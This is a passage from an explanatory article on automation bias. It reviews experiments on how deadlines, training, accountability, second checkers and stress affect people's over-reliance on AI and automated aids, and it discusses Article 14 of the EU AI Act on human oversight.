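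Navy researchers tried the prototype with experienced officers in demanding simulated missions. It is one of the few remedies developed with stress in mind. But comparing the prototype with older equipment can't show whether the history line reduced recency effects, because several features changed at once. A cleaner test would give officers the same reports in two orders, with and without the line, and measure whether the line reduced the effect of order on their judgements. Adelman and Bresnick planned a similar test for Patriot officers in 1995.

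Even when all the evidence stays visible, people may combine it badly. In the earlier example, the man's jaw pain and his low score should cancel out. A display could combine the two and show the same result whichever came first. But it would have to avoid counting evidence twice, since the HEART score already includes the patient's history.

### The conflict with deadlines

Many of these remedies work by slowing people down. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends extra clicks and disclaimers because they make users pause at important moments. But people facing a deadline have a reason to rush through the pause. The doctor with an ambulance on its way can type "strained muscle" into a compulsory box in two seconds, and the record will still show that she made her own judgment before seeing the AI's advice.

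In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure followed wrong advice less often when they made their own judgment before seeing it, but they took 55 seconds per case instead of 41. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, which had a 30-second limit, people who read ChatGPT's reasons accepted wrong advice more often and right advice less often. The experiments by Agudo, Buçinca and Kokje and their colleagues had no deadline, and none of them exposed participants to threat or sleep loss.

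In the invoice example, suppose the clerk has to enter her own decision before seeing each recommendation. If this takes half a minute per invoice, it will use 15 of the 30 minutes she had for checks, leaving time for five checks instead of ten. Even with the confidence labels to guide her, she will be left with about 1.9 errors instead of 0.8, unless her first judgements help her catch the rest. A remedy that reduces errors when people have plenty of time can therefore increase them when it takes time away from more effective checks.

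The rule takes less time if it applies only where it is likely to help. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing in a small share of cases, chosen partly by how uncertain the AI is. If the clerk has to judge first only on the ten invoices the AI is unsure about, she has time for eight checks and is left with about 1.2 errors before counting any benefit from the rule. Her first judgements would have to catch less than half an error, on average, to make up for the two checks she gave up. A delay need not waste time if people have something useful to do meanwhile. A doctor who has to wait 30 seconds for a risk score, for example, can spend them reading the ECG.

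## Training, accountability, incentives and rules

A clerk with 30 invoices to check loses checking time whenever her software makes her stop and think. Training also takes time, but she can do it on a quiet day, before any deadline. Her employer could also tell her she will be held accountable for mistakes, pay her for correct decisions, or have a colleague watch the same screen.

### Being told about failures and meeting them

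*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people about an aid's failures with letting them experience those failures. In the study, 24 engineering students ran the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft while doing two other small tasks. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the system's state themselves, but each reading took a mouse click and disappeared after ten seconds.

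All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid then handled all ten faults correctly for half of them. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. In the 100-minute test straight afterwards, the aid handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

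| | Only told about failures | Also met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

People who experienced missed alarms in training made far fewer omission errors the first time the aid missed a problem. By the second time, the group without this training did about as well, probably because it had now experienced a miss too. Each group had only about ten people, so only the large difference at the first miss is meaningful.

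The training did not reduce commission errors, in which students accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the readings needed to verify the aid's earlier diagnoses, while those who caught the error had opened 89%. But about a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that proved it wrong.

Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which the aid gave trainees wrong diagnoses instead of failing to raise alarms. The trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look for faults more while the aid reported none. People seem to become warier of the kind of failure they have met, but not of the aid in general. A doctor who has seen prescribing software miss a dangerous combination of drugs may check the prescriptions it passes more carefully but still accept a false alert.

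Experience with an aid may work better than a warning because it helps trainees estimate how often the aid misses a fault. The warning that "failures might occur" gives no rate. A trainee who initially considers every miss rate equally likely should estimate 25% after the aid misses two of ten faults, and 8% after it misses none of ten. The aid in the test missed 2 of 14 faults, or 14%.

By the same reasoning, a trainee who has learned to expect an aid to miss one fault in five may waste time on needless checks if the real aid misses only one in 500. She may correct this herself. According to later researchers' summaries, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that people dropped superfluous checks over time but kept the necessary ones. Nobody tested how long the benefit of the 2008 training lasted.

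### Briefings about automation bias

A briefing about automation bias costs much less than a simulator. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested such a briefing with 144 students in a study published in 2000, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students flew simulated flights with an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The gauges and map on the same screen were always right, and the students knew this.

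The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they had to check them. A third group also had to check, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Neither the requirement to check nor the training affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no effect on either kind of error.

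The briefing came with a real drop in commission errors, from 64% of the wrong instructions to 43%. Skitka reports that the briefed group did significantly better than both of the others. A rough calculation from her averages and standard deviations supports the difference from the first group, but the smaller difference from the second could be due to chance. The briefed group was also ordered to check, so learning about the bias may not have added anything to the effect of the order.

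The briefing may have helped only with wrong instructions because receiving one prompts people to remember the briefing and look at the gauge. When an alert is missing, nothing prompts them to check, so they have to scan the gauges constantly.

Too much faith in the aid doesn't seem to explain the errors. In another experiment in the same report, 40 students used an aid that was right 94% of the time. They guessed about 82%, so they trusted it less than it deserved, yet they followed 3.92 of six wrong instructions on average. Knowing that an aid makes mistakes is a reason to check, but people still have to do it while they are busy with something else. (Over all 100 events, students with the aid still made more correct responses than students without it, 89 compared with 84.)

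But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, found that neither a briefing nor display prompts reduced the errors of professional airline crews in a simulator. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is true in the sense that they cannot eliminate it, but the students' results suggest that instructions can sometimes reduce it. The trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025) can't show whether training reduces the bias, because all the doctors in it had taken the same course on AI.

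### A second person

In the student experiment, 48 people flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the people who flew alone.

Two people should do much better than one if they check independently. In this experiment, the average miss rate for unannounced events was about 31%, or 1.85 out of six. If two people each missed events at that rate, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 out of six.

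The members of each pair were far from independent. Both saw the same screen and the same advice, so anything that misled one could mislead the other. The co-pilot also had a list of multiplication problems to solve, and each could assume that the other was watching. Skitka cites an older study in which people trying to spot brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

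The 2001 study found that automation bias persisted in professional crews. But it tested only pairs, so it can't show how much a second pilot helps. A fairer test would have the second person judge the case before seeing the aid's answer or the first person's, because a colleague who merely confirms what is on the screen adds very little evidence.

### Accountability and the hiring dashboard

In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable for different parts of their work. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had reported in 1998 that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is only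 a correlation, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested accountability in people using an AI hiring aid. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for one job and then for another, with up to ten minutes for each. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose degree it did not recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

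Before starting, one group received basic instructions. A second also learned how the AI produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check. A third learned that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to check, and that they would have to explain their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told of responsibility |
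|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of their own decisions, from 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking, but people who received it did not choose significantly better applicants. The task may have been too easy to show a difference, since every group chose more than four of the five right applicants on average. Another possible reason is that, for the second job, the warning significantly increased only the use of transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which revealed none of the planted errors. People who opened more profiles did choose better, so a warning might have helped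 more if it had named the ratings' likely faults and where to look for them.

Warned participants also thought more highly of their own decisions, though these were no better. The questionnaire may explain part of this difference, since two of its four questions were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings unchecked.

The responsibility message had no significant effect on any of these measures. With the message, people opened an average of 2.2 more detailed pages for the first job, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 to a rise of 8. The difference between the warned and responsible groups could be due to chance, so these results don't show that the message worked less well than the warning.

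Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for why their result differs from the one in 2000. The first is that people perform better when they must answer for how they decide, but not when they must answer for the outcome. This fits the two experiments badly, because Kupfer's participants expected to explain their reasoning, while the students in 2000 answered for their performance and accuracy, which are closer to outcomes.

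The second explanation is more convincing. People in experiments expect the researchers to judge them, so even those given basic instructions may have felt responsible. The same could apply to pilots, who are already responsible for their passengers' lives and may already have felt almost as accountable as they could.

The ease of checking could also matter. The students on the simulated flights only had to glance at a gauge that was always right, while participants using the dashboard had to open several pages and work out whether an applicant met the requirements. Accountability may give people a reason to check without making them better at it. Payment and feedback together had a larger effect in Shaw and Nave's 2026 experiment, doubling the rejection of wrong advice.

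Kupfer and colleagues also showed half of the participants one matching score per applicant and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People with the single score spent less time on the overview page (106 seconds compared with 181 for the first job), but they did not spend less time on the detailed pages or choose worse applicants. The single score may simply have been quicker to read, so this is weak evidence that summarised data cause automation bias.

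The researchers suggest planting errors in a working system and pointing out the ones that users miss. This would maintain the kind of experience that helped the spacecraft operators. A hospital that planted a false "low risk" score would have to withdraw it before the patient went home.

### Knowing about AI

Training people about AI in general is a broader remedy than training them on one aid. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) studied whether people who know more about AI follow it more wisely. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a human or an AI.

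Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to using its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge of AI, then levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and whether the aid was described as more or less competent also affected how people used the advice.

People who know a little about AI may have seen what it can do but not how it fails. If so, a short introductory course could make some beginners rely on AI too much. But the study compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI rather than training them, and those who knew most may also have differed in education or experience with similar tasks.

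*Knowing Less About AI Makes People More Open to Having It* (The Conversation, 2025) reports, partly from survey data on 27 countries, that people with less knowledge of AI were more willing to use it. This seems to contradict the aversion among the least experienced, but people can be open to using AI without accepting its answer in a particular case. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* (Neuroscience News) reports that the people who knew most about AI overestimated their own performance with it the most, a mistake someone could make even while following the right amount of its advice.

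### Practising under stress

All the training described so far took place without added stress, although the flight and spacecraft simulations kept people busy. In stress exposure training, trainees first learn how stress affects them, then practise ways of coping, and finally perform the task while the instructor gradually adds noise, time pressure or other stressors. The US Navy's research programme after the Vincennes disaster helped to develop both this method and the prototype display.

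*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined 37 studies of a closely related method, with 1,837 participants. On average, the training reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. In *Does Stress Training Generalize to Novel Settings?* (Driskell, Johnston and Salas, 2001), people who trained with one stressor and one task kept much of the benefit when the researchers changed either one.

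These older studies tested people without AI aids, and better performance under stress does not necessarily mean better use of advice. There seems to be no published experiment in which people practised with an AI aid under stress and then faced wrong advice from it. Such practice might even do harm. If stress preserves well-learned responses, as Arnsten argues, trainees who practise under pressure with an aid that is always right may learn to accept its advice even when it is wrong. Training Patriot crews to trust their software carried the same risk.

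A useful experiment would train four groups, one for each combination of stress or no stress and failures or no failures of the aid, and then test all of them under stress. It would have to include both missed alerts and wrong advice, since the spacecraft operators learned only about the kind of failure they had met.

### Training against confirmation bias

Psychologists have had some success in training people against confirmation bias. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) gave people a single session with either a computer game or an instructional video. In the game, players made biased judgements, then received personal feedback and more practice. Across two experiments covering six biases, including confirmation bias, the games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19% at both times.

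The researchers measured bias with questions similar to those in the training, so people may have learned to recognise the questions. To address this objection, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, had 290 graduate students take the training either before or after a business case that, as far as the students knew, was unrelated. The case resembled the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Students trained before the case were less likely to choose the risky option that the evidence seemed at first to support.

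This is encouraging, though the students had no AI aid and faced no threat. The training teaches people to look for evidence against their first idea, which the doctor in the chest-pain case needed to do when she did not ask about stairs. The result does not show whether she would do so if the AI's output matched her first idea and an ambulance was on its way.

Recency effects may need more practice, since the students in Wang and colleagues' warship experiment lost theirs only after several rounds of it.

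### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses automation bias. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI that ranks job applicants. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. The article does not mention confirmation bias or recency effects.

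Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has delayed them, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 requires that people can be aware of the bias, but sets no limit on how many wrong recommendations they may accept. In the hiring experiment, the group warned that the dashboard could make mistakes chose no better than the others. Most of the spacecraft operators who were given only a warning missed the first silent fault. The strongest evidence for awareness comes from the briefing for student pilots, but even after it they followed 43% of the wrong instructions with a correct gauge in front of them.

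Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes an argument by Ruschemeier and Hondrich that the law separates automated decisions from human ones too sharply. A person may be formally responsible for a decision while in practice the machine's output determines the outcome. The dashboard would have allowed this, since its first page was enough to fill the five places.

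The article requires more than awareness. It also includes the power to override an aid, which matters if a hospital would otherwise discipline a doctor for disagreeing with a score. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate checks are important because the student pairs who watched one screen together did no better than people alone. The second check will help only if the second person compares the faces without knowing that the first one accepted the match.

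Providers could also test whether oversight works by planting wrong recommendations and missed cases among ordinary ones, under the deadlines and workload of the real job. They would have to count how often users reject correct advice. They would also have to plant many errors, because even if users caught 20 out of 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.
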